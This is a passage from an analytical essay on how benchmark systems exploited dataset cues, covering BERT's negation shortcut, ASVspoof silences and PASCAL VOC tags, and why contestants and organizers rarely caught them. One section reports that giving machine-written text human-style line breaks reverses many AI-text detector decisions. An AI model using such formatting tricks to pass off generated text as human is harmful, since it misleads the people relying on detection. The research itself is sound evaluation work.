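The rule gets 57 per cent over the whole dataset, seven points better than guessing, but only 51.5 per cent on the test set. The cue appears in more of the test items, but it points to the right warrant barely more than half the time. "Not" alone therefore explains almost none of BERT's 77 per cent. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and strong ones in phrases such as "will not" and "cannot". They also found that, on the items that were easy for each system, BERT relied on "not" less than two simpler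 systems did. They think it had learned when to ignore the word and use subtler combinations.

### Adding up the best runs

Niven and Kao next trained BERT on incomplete items that left no argument to understand. With only the two warrants, its best run scored 71 per cent. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Since 71 + 4 + 2 = 77, BERT's best score on complete items, they concluded that cues account for its entire performance.

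This sum is unsound. It uses the best of 20 runs in each condition, and the typical runs follow a very different pattern:

| What BERT was given | Best of 20 runs | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Warrants and reason | 75.0% | 57.4% |
| Warrants and claim | 73.2% | 50.3% |
| Everything | 77.0% | 71.2% |

At the median, adding the reason lowers the score by ten points and adding the claim lowers it by 17. The same arithmetic would predict 67.5 − 10.1 − 17.2 = 40.2 per cent for the complete items, which is worse than guessing. The actual figure is 71.2. The low medians may partly reflect failed training. There were only 1,210 training items, and in five of the 20 runs on complete items BERT learned almost nothing. Taking the best run hides these failures, but it also selects the luckiest result. Even without failures, the gains need not add up, because the reason and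 the claim might help with the same items. In the Story Cloze contest, adding the two parts' gains over chance would have predicted 90 per cent for the winner, which scored 75.

The warrants-only result is still damaging. The median run scored 67.5 per cent with no argument to analyze, so most of BERT's gain over chance was possible without one. But this result only shows what information the warrants contain, and a system trained on complete items may use different information. The information in the warrants may also go beyond common words. In the Google item, the right warrant is also the true one, so a system that knew something about search engines could choose it without reading the claim.

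### The mirrored arguments

The design of the items allowed Niven and Kao to get better evidence by adding a copy of each item with its claim negated. In the copy of the Google item, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the warrant that was wrong before is now right. Each pair of warrants therefore occurs twice in the combined data, with opposite answers. A system that uses only the warrants will choose the same one both times and be right exactly once, so it scores 50 per cent. This is true whether it relies on the word "not", some combination of words that nobody has identified, or which warrant is true.

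BERT was trained on the original items and tested on the mirrored data. Its best run scored 53 per cent, and the median was 50.5 per cent.

This is an intervention test like Pfungst's. It is stronger evidence than the sum because BERT was given the complete items, so we don't have to infer how the full system works from what a system given only part of each item can do, and because it doesn't depend on adding figures together. Picking the best of 20 runs now makes Niven and Kao's conclusion harder to support, yet even the best run was close to chance.

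A system that reasoned about everything else but overlooked the negation in the claim would also score about 50 per cent on this test. The result therefore shows that BERT was not connecting the warrant to the claim correctly, as the task requires, but it does not show what BERT was doing instead. When Niven and Kao also trained BERT on negated claims, it scored above chance. They attributed this to further cues in combinations of claims and warrants and promised the details in a later paper, so the explanation is only their assertion here.

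Their verdict that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension" is fair for BERT trained on the original data, but it does not automatically extend to the contest. They give mirrored results for BERT, which was not an entry, but not for GIST, the system that won.

### Line breaks in the detection of machine-written text

Organizers, as well as paid writers, can introduce cues into text. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) traced one cue to the way organizers had copied documents. They examined data for systems meant to tell human writing from language model output, including data from shared tasks in 2024 and 2025.

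Their probe was a logistic regression with 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the frequency of punctuation, capitals and line breaks. It had no information about which words a text contained. They scored it by macro-F1, which measures how well a system finds each of the two classes without false alarms and averages the two results. A perfect system scores 1, and guessing on balanced data gives about 0.5. On ten collections of scientific texts, the probe scored between 0.833 and 0.997.

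The highest scores came from three collections of abstracts from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers. The human abstracts kept their original line breaks, with a typical line of 76 characters, a convention left over from screens 80 characters wide. The language models returned each abstract as a single block. In the data for the 2024 contest, every human abstract contained a double space somewhere, compared with 2 per cent of the machine-written ones, so the rule "a double space means a human" is right 99 per cent of the time. By 2025 double spaces no longer helped to tell the two apart, but about 91 per cent of human abstracts still had line breaks, compared with 26 per cent of machine-written ones. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave all the texts the same formatting, the probe's scores on the three collections fell to between 0.73 and 0.75.

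They then compared the probe with the best results from the contests:

| Contest | Probe, on arXiv abstracts | Best contest score cited |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2024, English | 0.997 macro-F1 | 0.975 accuracy |
| COLING 2025, English | 0.951 macro-F1 | 0.831 macro-F1 |

They say that the probe matched or exceeded the winners, but the two columns report scores on different texts. According to *SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024), the arXiv abstracts were only in the training and development data. The organizers ranked the teams on 34,272 student essays and their machine-written counterparts, a kind of text they had kept secret until the test. The 0.975 score also came from an unofficial entry, submitted under the wrong file name, and the official winner scored 0.969. In 2025 the organizers again took the test texts from other sources, including essays and peer reviews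 (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025, *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*). The comparison shows how easy the abstracts were to classify, but not how the winners got their scores.

The 2025 winner, a system from the company Advacheck, cannot have relied on line breaks. It is based on the language model DeBERTa-v3, which uses a tokenizer to cut text into pieces before processing it. This tokenizer discards line breaks and extra spaces. Voznyuk works for Advacheck, so she has an interest in a finding that clears its system, but anyone can check how the tokenizer behaves.

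RoBERTa, another common language model, was more vulnerable to formatting cues because its tokenizer keeps line breaks. Trained on the arXiv abstracts, it scored at least 0.995 on further abstracts from the same collection. On four collections where formatting did not reveal the answer, it scored 0.333, the same as a system that gives one answer to every text. After Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardized the formatting of the training texts, its average on those four rose to 0.652. DeBERTa-v3, which had no access to the line breaks, scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the abstracts, so a comparison there would have favored RoBERTa even though it was relying on line breaks.

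The 2025 contest used RoBERTa as its English baseline. Its accuracy was 96.2 per cent on development texts from the same sources as the training data, 83.1 per cent on a second development set from other sources and 74.9 per cent on the final test. Reliance on formatting may explain part of this fall, but the later sets also contained new kinds of text and output from newer language models. The weakness did not show up on a random split of the data, only on texts from new sources.

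Finally, Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested three detectors that anyone can download. They gave machine-written texts the line breaks and spacing typical of human writing, without changing any words. As a control, they gave the same texts typical machine formatting. On the arXiv abstracts, the human formatting reversed between 42 and 58 per cent of one detector's correct decisions, beyond the effect of the control. The paper's own abstract gives 20 to 27 per cent, but in the results section these figures are the average fall in the detector's score across all the machine-written abstracts. This detector had caught fewer than half of them before the change. A second detector, from OpenAI, was less affected by the formatting, and the average score of the third, RADAR, hardly changed.

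In one collection, line breaks were more common in the machine-written texts, and the effect on the most sensitive detector was reversed, as expected if the detector was responding to the formatting. None of the three detectors had been trained on these collections, so they must have learned from other data to treat line breaks as a sign of human writing. None was a contest entry, and the study includes no such test of the 2024 contest winner.

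## Why did contestants seldom ask how their systems worked?

Most of the people who exposed these cues were researchers who came to the data later, sometimes years later. The contestants had worked with the data first and knew their own systems best, so it is odd that they didn't find more of the cues themselves.

Contestants may have had little to gain from asking. A high rank can bring publications, prizes and jobs, and finding a flaw in a winning system makes the win less valuable. Contestants may also have lacked the tools to examine complicated systems, or believed that a good score on held-out data was proof enough. The lack of tools is the weakest of these explanations outside image recognition.

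### How contestants spend their time

The most detailed figures come from medical imaging. Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Biomedical image analysis competitions*, analyzed 249 questionnaires from people who had entered the 2021 contests at MICCAI, a large medical-imaging conference. Respondents filled them in before they knew their rank, so it could not influence their answers.

The typical respondent spent 80 working hours developing a method. More than half of respondents were master's or doctoral students, and 54 per cent had never entered a machine-learning contest before. The researchers asked respondents what had taken up most of their work before they decided to submit anything, and allowed up to three answers.

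| Main work before deciding to submit | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Developing the method | 73% |
| Running a baseline method | 46% |
| Analyzing the data and labels | 44% |
| Tuning settings | 31% |
| Reading the literature | 26% |
| Analyzing failures | 18% |
| Checking that the contest's design was reasonable | 15% |

Some of the other 82 per cent probably analyzed failures too, but did not count it among their three main activities. Nearly a third of all respondents said they had run out of time. Most of these thought more time would have substantially improved their system's performance, which suggests they would have spent it trying to get better results.

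Few teams included anyone who could have recognized a misleading cue. A computer scientist may not know that a mark on a scan comes from a hospital's routine and has nothing to do with the disease. Only 47 teams, or 22 per cent, had an expert in the medical field, and in about 11 of those teams the expert helped analyze failures.

By their own account, these contestants did not care much about prizes. Seventy per cent said they took part to exchange knowledge and 65 per cent to compare their method with others. Half wanted to be part of the contest's joint publication, 42 per cent wanted to win, and 16 per cent mentioned awards or prize money. People may prefer to give respectable answers, and some of the contests offered no money, but the figures still suggest that not everyone was chasing first place.

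*Why is the winner the best?* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2023) also compared the answers with the final rankings. Of the winners, 64 per cent had set out to win, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Winners also spent 10 per cent of their development time analyzing failures, while the others spent 5 per cent, or about four hours out of a typical 80. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the survey included only 22 winners. Eight characteristics differed significantly between winners and the rest at the usual 5 per cent threshold, but time spent on failures was not one of them, and none of the eight remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. In a separate survey, 38 winners rated handling failures among the most important strategies, along with knowing the best existing methods and designing for the contest's metric. The researchers expect prize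 money and rank to matter much more on Kaggle.

Even a contestant who studies a system's failures may miss a shortcut, because a shortcut mostly produces right answers. Someone who looks through the horse pictures that the Fisher vector classifier missed will see horses without a copyright tag, and may conclude that the system needs more pictures of horses. Studying failures exposes a cue only if the cue sometimes causes wrong answers. To find the tag, a contestant would have to examine the pictures the classifier got right, and someone trying to raise a score has no obvious reason to do that.

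Researchers seldom publish even ordinary failure analysis. In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) planned to classify the mistakes made by text-generation systems, using papers from the field's conferences, but gave up because so few papers described any. Among papers that presented a system, none of 16 included a systematic error analysis in 2010, one of 20 did in 2015, and four of 35 did in 2020. The barriers they name include page limits, the effort involved, and reviewers' willingness to accept papers without an error analysis. The sample was of conference papers in general rather than contest reports, but contestants write for the same reviewers.

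### A contest that asked for analysis

The organizers of SemEval-2018 Task 12, the contest on unstated assumptions in arguments, tried to reduce the pressure to care only about rank. When Ivan Habernal announced the scores on February 7, 2018, in SemEval's *Official results published*, he told teams that analysis was more important than a top rank and encouraged them to test hypotheses and report ideas that had failed. SemEval would accept every paper that described its system clearly, regardless of score, so a team could admit a flaw without risking publication.

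The schedule made this advice hard to follow. Papers were due on February 26, 19 days after the results. Two days before that deadline, Habernal told teams in *SemEval deadlines extended* that they had until March 5, 26 days after the results. He had originally asked for four to six pages, but SemEval's normal limit was four. A contestant asked which limit applied, and the day before the new deadline, Habernal's co-organizer Henning Wachsmuth confirmed that it was four pages, with exceptions for good reasons.

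Teams could have examined their systems before the results came out. According to SemEval's contest page, the trial phase opened on June 1, 2017, and the test phase on January 8, 2018. Teams therefore had seven months with labeled training and development data, which was enough to train a system on items with parts removed. They also had computing power to spare. *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) describes an entry called HHU that combined 623 trained models and scored 53.4 per cent, while the organizers' random guesser scored 52.7. Training one more model without the claims would have added very little computation.

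A team's report could analyze what improved its system's score without examining how the system worked. In the abstract of *SNU_IDS at SemEval-2018 Task 12*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2018) mention a quantitative analysis of how much their system gained from components trained on machine-translation data. That analysis is useful to anyone who wants a higher score, but it doesn't show whether the system needs the whole argument.

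One team did try withholding part of the input. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao, who later exposed BERT's reliance on cues, had come fourth in the contest with 59.0 per cent. Further tuning after the contest raised their system's average to 64.43 per cent, according to *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Niven and Kao, 2018). They then trained a version on the reason and the two warrants, without the claim. Although nobody can tell which warrant is right without the claim, the average fell only to 60.60 per cent, so the system kept almost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. They suspected it was "not necessarily learning the intended task".

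They had come even closer to the cause, but missed it because of how they counted negations. They found negations in about 70 per cent of the training items and reported that the warrant with the negation was right half the time. That would make negation useless as a cue, so they studied whether it mattered which warrant came first. A year later Niven and Kao counted only the training items in which just one warrant contained "not", and found that this warrant was right 65 per cent of the time.

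Niven and Kao worked under the same deadlines as everyone else and still included the experiment in a short paper. This shows that contestants could run such an experiment, but it doesn't explain why others didn't. Niven and Kao also had less to lose than the winning team, since a score of 59 per cent on a two-way choice would have impressed few people.

### Were the tools missing?

Some of the flaws were discovered after new tools were invented, as we would expect if a lack of tools had held contestants back. Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance propagation to find the tags on the horse pictures, and they overlooked the padding on the aeroplane pictures until they had a program to sort the heatmaps.

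Existing methods could have exposed most of the cues in language and speech. Gururangan and colleagues exposed SNLI's artifacts by giving an ordinary text classifier only the hypotheses. Anyone able to enter the Story Cloze contest could have trained a system on the endings alone. Chettri and Sturm cut 60 milliseconds from the start of each recording, which any audio editor can do. In Task 12, Habernal and colleagues read the 32 test items that all the systems had answered correctly and saw that every correct warrant contained a negation. In items that no system had solved, they found negations in the incorrect warrants.

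Some of these checks require more insight than others. A contestant will think of trimming the start of a recording only if they already suspect a problem there. Withholding part of the input requires no such suspicion, because a contestant can remove each part in turn and see whether the score falls. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain why contestants rarely ran that check.

Contestants may have seldom asked how their systems worked because they had not yet seen anyone do it, rather than because they lacked the tools. Schlegel and colleagues found a steep rise in papers on weaknesses in language-inference data, and that rise follows a few well-known demonstrations more closely than it follows any new tool. Text classifiers were already decades old by then.

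### Why a held-out test seemed to be enough

Researchers had good reasons to trust tests on unseen data. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of benchmarking, describes how Bill Highleyman and a colleague tried other people's methods in the 1960s on handwritten characters the pair had collected. One method had recognized 78.4 per cent of characters in its inventors' own tests but recognized only 19.6 per cent of Highleyman's. Woody Bledsoe, one of the inventors, later trained his system on characters from 40 of Highleyman's 50 writers and tested it on the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first documented use of separate training and test data.

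A method that exposes a gap of almost 60 points deserves a good reputation. But Bledsoe's test was harder than the random division that became standard, because every test character came from a new person. A system that relied on one writer's habits would have failed it, but might have passed a test on more characters from the same writers.

Habernal's exchange with a contestant in January 2018 shows how much people trusted a well-run test. Under the rules in SemEval's *Test phase and organizational info*, only a team's last submission counted, and teams could not see their scores until the test phase ended. The contestant asked whether his team could submit unranked results from other models. Habernal replied that a single attempt "exactly simulates the real scenario where the future is unknown". The training arguments came from debates between 2011 and 2015 and the test arguments from 2017,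 so most of the test topics were also new.

These were good precautions against overfitting. But paid workers had written the warrants for every year by the same procedure, and many of their habits carried over. BERT later scored well above chance on the 2017 items when given only the warrants.

Habernal was an organizer, and nobody has shown that contestants held the same belief, though it would be surprising if they hadn't. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, includes the held-out test among the conventions that define the field's research culture. Hardt writes that researchers take benchmarks for granted and expect them to work because they have worked before. Such a shared belief would help explain why researchers published more than 60 papers on the ASVspoof 2017 data with hardly any inquiry into what the systems had learned. Most of those researchers had no contest deadline, but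 they also had little to gain by undermining their own results, so the papers fit the incentive explanation equally well.

### Contestants who looked for leaks

Some data-mining contestants searched their data thoroughly and found what was wrong with it, so neither trust in the test nor a lack of tools can explain their case. The team that won the 2008 KDD Cup by using patient numbers was very good at this kind of search. According to the introduction to her chapter, *Lessons Learned from Data Competitions*, Claudia Perlich won the KDD Cup four times between 2003 and 2009, as well as three other contests, and learned a great deal about leakage along the way. She later organized contests herself.

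The team lost nothing by publishing the leak, because the ranking was final and they had won within the rules. They had no scientific claim to withdraw, since they had never believed that using a patient number was a way of reading X-rays. The report made them look observant, and the same material led to a longer paper in 2009 and contributed to a theory of leakage in 2012. Disclosing the leak during the contest would have given their rivals the advantage.

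When a contestant's system already relies on a hidden shortcut, finding the shortcut adds nothing to the score, and removing it can lower the score. Of the five replay detectors that Chettri and colleagues studied, the network adapted from the 2017 winner had the lowest error rate. If its builders had retrained it on trimmed speech while the other four systems stayed the same, it would have fallen from first place to third. If they had discovered the problem after winning, they would have had to admit that their system was much worse at recognizing replayed speech than it had seemed.

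Contests reward people for finding cues they can add to a system, but give them almost no reason to look for cues the system has found by itself. I think this describes the incentives better than the claim that contestants don't care about their data.

The fear of disclosure may still be exaggerated. The Washington team won the Story Cloze contest and published the evidence that its system hardly needed the stories. Niven and Kao's criticism of BERT, which included a test that invalidated their own best score, appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Neither team seems to have suffered. But both teams chose to publish, and anyone who found a shortcut and kept quiet about it is missing from the record.

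### The contest as a sport

A public leaderboard can change what people want from a contest. Orr and Kang's main example is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a system that predicted customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. Many entered for the data, because researchers outside large companies rarely had access to 100 million ratings. Over time, Orr and Kang argue, contestants came to define success by their position on the leaderboard, and in the final hours they kept refreshing the page to see where they stood.

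The winning system combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. The system would also have been very difficult to explain, and the rules gave contestants no reason to try. This history is good evidence of what the contest rewarded, but weaker evidence of what individual contestants wanted, which Orr and Kang did not set out to measure.

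Some of the strongest criticism came from people comfortable with contests. In 2018, D. Sculley, who later worked at Kaggle, and several co-authors argued that machine learning was advancing faster than its standards of evidence, partly because of incentives. Their short position paper relied on examples and did not measure how common the problem was. In 2025, Sculley and colleagues credited traditional benchmarking with decades of remarkable progress and argued that generative AI had broken it. The two views are compatible, since a field can progress while many of its papers leave high scores unexplained.

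### What nobody has asked contestants

The surveys covered related topics, but not why contestants seldom asked how their systems worked. Eisenmann and colleagues asked about time spent on failures, which doesn't show whether contestants tested what produced the successes. Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, collected 175 responses from language researchers about taking part in contests and organizing them. They sought opinions on how such contests should work and used the responses to draw up a checklist for organizers. Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, in *Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research*, surveyed researchers about what keeps them from analyzing errors, which again concerns wrong answers rather than how systems reach correct ones.

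A useful survey would ask contestants whether they had ever tested a suspected shortcut in their own system, what they found, and whether they published it. It would have to be anonymous, and even then people might not remember accurately. It would be easier for a few readers to go through the 184 papers by contestants in the SemEval-2018 proceedings and count the teams that withheld part of the input to test their systems. If the share were similar among high-ranked and low-ranked teams, the idea that winners avoid looking for shortcuts would be much less plausible.

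*Position*, the 2026 proposal to judge papers by their ideas, would change the incentives. Researchers would begin with a claim about how a system works and derive a "signature", a pattern of behavior that should appear if the claim is right. They would then design an experiment to detect that pattern, with controls in which nothing should change. Reviewers would not reject a paper mainly because it lacked a record score. For example, a team that believed its network recognized the traces left by a loudspeaker would have to predict that trimming the silence from genuine speech would make no difference. The network adapted from the ASVspoof winner would have failed this test, because it rejected about half of the genuine recordings after trimming.

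The proposal assumes that researchers currently underreport results that reveal how a system works. This is plausible, but the proposal includes no count of how often it happens. The proposal would also affect papers more than contests. Contest organizers still need a score to decide who wins, and a team that spent its last week testing for shortcuts could lose to one that spent it tuning.

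## Why did organizers seldom catch the flaws?

Organizers have no rank to lose if someone discovers a shortcut, and they have every team's answers to every test example, which no contestant has. Some of them studied those answers at length. The organizers of PASCAL VOC suspected that systems were using water to recognize boats. The organizers of the SemEval-2018 contest on unstated assumptions described the negation cue in print a year before Niven and Kao did. Yet organizers seldom followed up such observations with a test or a repair.

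### Easy and hard pictures in PASCAL VOC

The VOC organizers asked about shortcuts early on. In a 2010 paper on the contest's first three years, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues set out to analyze whether systems were learning "the object or its context" from the pictures. *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*, a chapter illustrated partly with pictures from the 2005 contest, warned more generally that some algorithms might exploit a dataset's restrictions, such as uncluttered backgrounds, and fail where those restrictions didn't apply.

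The organizers published their most thorough analysis, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in 2015, three years after the last contest. They took 73 sets of answers that teams had submitted since 2009. For each kind of object, they made a grid with a row for every system and a column for every test picture that contained the object. A program placed similar rows and columns next to each other, and the organizers looked for groups of pictures that most systems got right or wrong. In the easiest group of horse pictures, which 95 per cent of systems got right on average, the horses were large and unobstructed, with their legs clearly visible. In the hardest group, which no system got right, the horses were small or largely hidden. The organizers attributed the difficulty to size, obstruction, lighting, viewpoint and clutter.

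The photographs in this grid were not the 2007 ones in which Lapuschkin and colleagues later found the copyright tag, so the organizers did not overlook the tag here. They would probably have missed it even in a grid of the 2007 photographs, because only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, and someone asking what the easy pictures had in common would have seen clear views of horses. The grid also left out every picture without the object, so it could not show a system mistaking a car for a horse.

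The organizers learned more by comparing two tasks. In the classification task, a system determines whether a picture contains a boat. In the detection task, it also has to draw a box around the boat. After a correction for how common each object was, boats ranked sixth of the 20 kinds of object for classification but only 16th for detection. The organizers suggested that a system can use an expanse of water to infer that a picture contains a boat, but not to locate it. They published this a year before Lapuschkin and colleagues' heatmaps highlighted the water. Horses ranked fifth for classification and sixth for detection, so the same comparison gave no sign of a problem with them. The comparison works best when a system can use a cue in place of the object in most pictures.

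Everingham and colleagues did not call it a fault to use water to recognize boats. Boats are usually on water outside the contest too, and contestants were deliberately adding information about the surroundings. The team that won the 2010 detection task, for instance, had improved an existing method partly by giving it more context. An organizer who considers context legitimate has little reason to investigate each use of it, and a correct answer earns the same credit whether the method relied on water or on a copyright tag.

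The organizers did treat one cue as a fault. In a side contest on recognizing what people in photographs were doing, they had marked each person with a box. Critics at the 2011 workshop pointed out that the shape of the box could help to distinguish walking and running from other actions. In 2012 the organizers added a separate version that marked each person with a single point on the torso, which removed nearly all of that information. The fix was easy, but it depended on someone at the workshop noticing the cue.

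### The hidden recordings in ASVspoof 2019

The organizers of ASVspoof 2019 went further than studying the answers. In *ASVspoof 2019*, Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) first broke down the results for artificial voices by the 13 methods that produced the fakes in the test set. They measured performance by a cost that combines the mistakes of the fake-voice detector with those of the system that identifies the speaker. A cost of 0 means no mistakes, and 1 means the detector is no help. The winner's cost was 0.07 overall but 0.44 on one method, A17, which was the worst case for all the leading systems.

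They also separated the methods that contestants had training examples of from those that were entirely new. The leading systems did about as well on the new methods as on the familiar ones, as the organizers had hoped. One explanation they offered was that the new methods left traces similar to those of the old ones.

The short silences in fake recordings come from trimmed training recordings, not from one particular kind of synthesizer, so a detector that relied on silence would appear to handle unfamiliar synthesis methods well. Breaking down results by method can expose a cue that works for only some fakes, but when most fakes share the cue, the detector appears to be working. To catch the flaw, the organizers would have had to sort the recordings by length of silence, and they had no reason to do so unless they already suspected that silence was the cue. Nobody has shown how much the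 leading entries relied on silence, because Müller and colleagues tested other systems.

For the contest's other task, on replayed speech, the organizers simulated the rooms and loudspeakers by computer so that they could control them. They also hid 540 genuine and 2,160 replayed recordings, made in three real rooms, among the test files, but did not count these toward the ranking. The table gives equal error rates for the organizers' two baselines and the five best single systems (entries that used only one detector).

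| System | Simulated replays | Real replays |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5% | 19.7% |
| Second | 1.1% | 37.0% |
| Third | 1.2% | 25.0% |
| Fourth | 1.3% | 41.1% |
| Fifth | 1.7% | 32.6% |
| Simple baseline 1 | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Simple baseline 2 | 13.5% | 29.4% |

The best system made about a twentieth as many errors as the first baseline on the simulated recordings, but more than the baseline on the real ones. Nautsch and colleagues thought the systems had either adapted too closely to the simulation or could not handle background noise, which the simulation lacked. They called the size of the gap a cause for concern.

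The organizers did catch this, by changing the data instead of looking harder at the answers. The change did not identify a cue, however, and there was no equivalent for the artificial voices, where the uneven silences were. Nautsch and colleagues admitted that they had "learned surprisingly little about the artefacts or the cues" that separate genuine speech from fake.

### Three warnings in the argument task

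The organizers of the contest on unstated assumptions had better evidence than anyone else. Two pieces of it appeared before the contest in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the data and announced the plan for a contest.

The organizers had tried a language model that was given only the two warrants, the candidate assumptions, and chose the less probable one. Paid workers had written the wrong warrant first and then edited it into the right one, and the organizers thought the editing might have left the right one slightly less coherent. On the 316 development items the model scored 61.7 per cent, close to the 63.8 per cent of their best neural network, which was given the whole argument. The model's score was 11.7 points above guessing, about four times the typical random error for that many items. On the 444 test items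 it scored exactly 50.0 per cent, and the organizers described it as basically random there.

The organizers had a partial-input baseline, the check that later exposed the flaws in SNLI. It gave a clear warning on one set of data but none on the test set, which they gave more weight, as good practice recommends. When the contest opened, the only official baseline was random guessing.

In their other experiment, Habernal and colleagues added mirrored arguments, like the ones Niven and Kao later used as a test, to the training data. Networks trained on the enlarged data did no better than chance. Habernal and colleagues suggested that opposing claims were worded too similarly for the networks to tell apart, and concluded that nobody could solve the task just by looking at words and phrases.

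Niven and Kao cite this experiment as a forerunner of their own and say that mirroring makes the cues in the warrants useless. The two explanations are compatible, since to a network that ignores the "not" in a claim, the original and mirrored versions are the same argument with opposite answers. But the organizers did not draw one consequence of their explanation. If the networks could not distinguish a claim from its opposite, they could not have been choosing warrants by working out which one supported the claim, so their above-chance scores on the original data must have come from something else.

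The last warning came from the contest's organizers. The right warrant was often the negation of the wrong one. After reading the items that every system had solved, Habernal and colleagues called this negation an "artifact" and traced it to the way the workers had written the warrants. To fix this, they proposed doubling the test set by adding a mirrored copy of every item.

None of this is in the abstract of their report. The abstract says external knowledge "is key" to the task, although the report's conclusion says only that it "may be key". The evidence was that the strongest entries used networks already trained on natural language inference. GIST, the winner, had been trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, in which negation is a cue for contradiction, so its advantage may not have come from knowledge in the ordinary sense. The organizers had expected outside knowledge to matter. During the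 contest, Habernal (2018) told teams in a forum post, *Using external knowledge*, that the data was probably too small to train a network from scratch and was not really meant for that. The ranking matched this expectation, which may be why the abstract mentions external knowledge but not the artifact.

### Reading examples one at a time

Organizers worked hard to check their data, but they mostly checked one example at a time. In VOC's later years, checking took about half of the annotators' time. They checked that objects had the right labels and outlines, so a correctly labeled horse with a copyright tag under it would pass. The argument data went through eight steps, and in several of them workers judged whether individual warrants made sense.

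Contestants' complaints were also about single examples. In September 2017, mill5970 (2017) objected in *Issues with the Training Data* to an item on whether unpaid internships exploit students. The item's reason was that interns replace employees, and the warrant marked correct was that this harms the company's bottom line. Habernal agreed that the other warrant seemed correct and explained that he had mostly checked the development and test data by hand. Two months later another contestant listed misspellings, such as "Schoold" for "school", and pairs of warrants that hardly differed in meaning. Within five days Habernal had gone through all 1,526 training and development items and corrected the data, but nobody in the exchange mentioned negation.

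Niven and Kao's figures show why the flaw was easy to miss. In the development data, 44 per cent of items had "not" in only one warrant, and that warrant was right 62 per cent of the time. Someone who read 50 random items would see about 22 of this kind, and the warrant with "not" would be right in about 14. Chance alone would produce 14 or more out of 22 about one time in seven. In the whole training set, the warrant with "not" was right in roughly 520 of 800 such items, where chance would give about 400. Few people would notice the pattern by reading items, but a simple count would have made it unmistakable.

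Habernal and colleagues had read 50 of their best network's wrong answers before the contest and found no pattern. They found one later because they had the answers from all the entries and could pick out the items that every system had solved. The VOC organizers used much the same method on their pictures. It worked on the arguments because many systems had learned the same cue and the easiest items all contained it. A cue that appears in a fifth of the pictures, or that only some systems use, would not stand out.

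### Answers without systems

Contestants usually keep their systems and hand over only the answers. VOC teams submitted a confidence score for each picture, and Everingham and colleagues looked for fair ways to compare methods using only these predictions. They repeatedly drew random samples of the test pictures to see whether the ranking would change. They also combined the 2012 entries into a "super-classifier", which beat the best single entry on 17 of the 20 kinds of object. In the argument contest, Habernal and colleagues tested whether the difference in scores between each pair of systems could be due to luck, and found that only three entries were significantly better than the random guesser.

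These comparisons are careful, but they only compare systems with one another or with chance. If all the leading systems share a shortcut, the differences between them will not reveal it. A score well above chance doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because a shortcut also beats chance. The organizers needed to know how well a system could score without being able to do the task, and only the argument task's organizers had tried to find out.

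Organizers relied on teams to tell them how their systems worked. In *Short descriptions of participating system available for review*, Habernal (2018) asked teams to check the summaries for the contest report, because the organizers had reworded the teams' own descriptions and might have misunderstood them. One team had sent no description. The ASVspoof organizers promised teams anonymity. Their analysis cites papers by four of the five leading teams in the artificial-voice task, but none by the winner, whose entry combined seven neural networks.

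This arrangement made it hard to follow up a suspicion. An organizer who suspected that the winning system relied on a copyright tag could not paste the tag onto a picture of a car and run the system again. But organizers write the test, so they can add altered examples before anyone submits, as the hidden replay recordings show. They can also build a partial-input baseline without access to the entries. Lack of access therefore explains why organizers did not test the winners afterward, but not why they set up so few checks beforehand.

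### Money and the organizers' own stake

University groups will hesitate to throw a dataset away because building one is expensive for them. The argument data cost about $6,000, including trial runs. ASVspoof 2019 involved six institutes and 19 data contributors, and Nautsch and colleagues expected to need more funding to keep the contests going. VOC depended on an EU-funded research network.

Lack of money does not explain the missing checks well. The organizers of the argument contest already had a language model that took only the warrants as input. They had also written two opposing claims for every debate, so they could have mirrored the test set at little cost. When Niven and Kao mirrored it, they found most of the negated claims elsewhere in the data, and a native English speaker wrote the rest.

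Organizers also want people to enter. Nautsch and colleagues had heard that some ASVspoof results could not be reproduced, but did not intend to require reproducibility because this might put teams off. In *ASVspoof 2019*, an earlier report on the same contest, Todisco, Wang and colleagues (2019) noted that teams had only to submit scores and, with a record number of entries, called the approach "a resounding success". Requiring teams to hand over or explain their systems would have worked against the aim of attracting entries.

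The claim that organizers hid flaws to protect their datasets is harder to support. The argument task's organizers named the artifact in their report, the ASVspoof organizers published the winners' poor results on real recordings, and the VOC organizers wrote about the water. If their stake in the data had an effect, it was probably on what they emphasized. For example, the abstract of the argument task's report mentions external knowledge but not negation.

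### Repairs and the survival of old versions

Once a flaw was public, organizers' responses depended largely on whether another edition was coming. VOC's organizers changed the box task for the next contest. The ASVspoof organizers released corrected 2017 data in 2018, though some of the digital silence remained, and a group that included the Story Cloze Test's creator collected new endings within a year of the contest. VOC had been over for four years when Lapuschkin and colleagues reported the copyright tag in 2016, so there was no next edition to fix. Müller and colleagues reported the uneven silences in 2021, the year of the next ASVspoof contest, so its organizers may have had no time to react before releasing data with the same cue.

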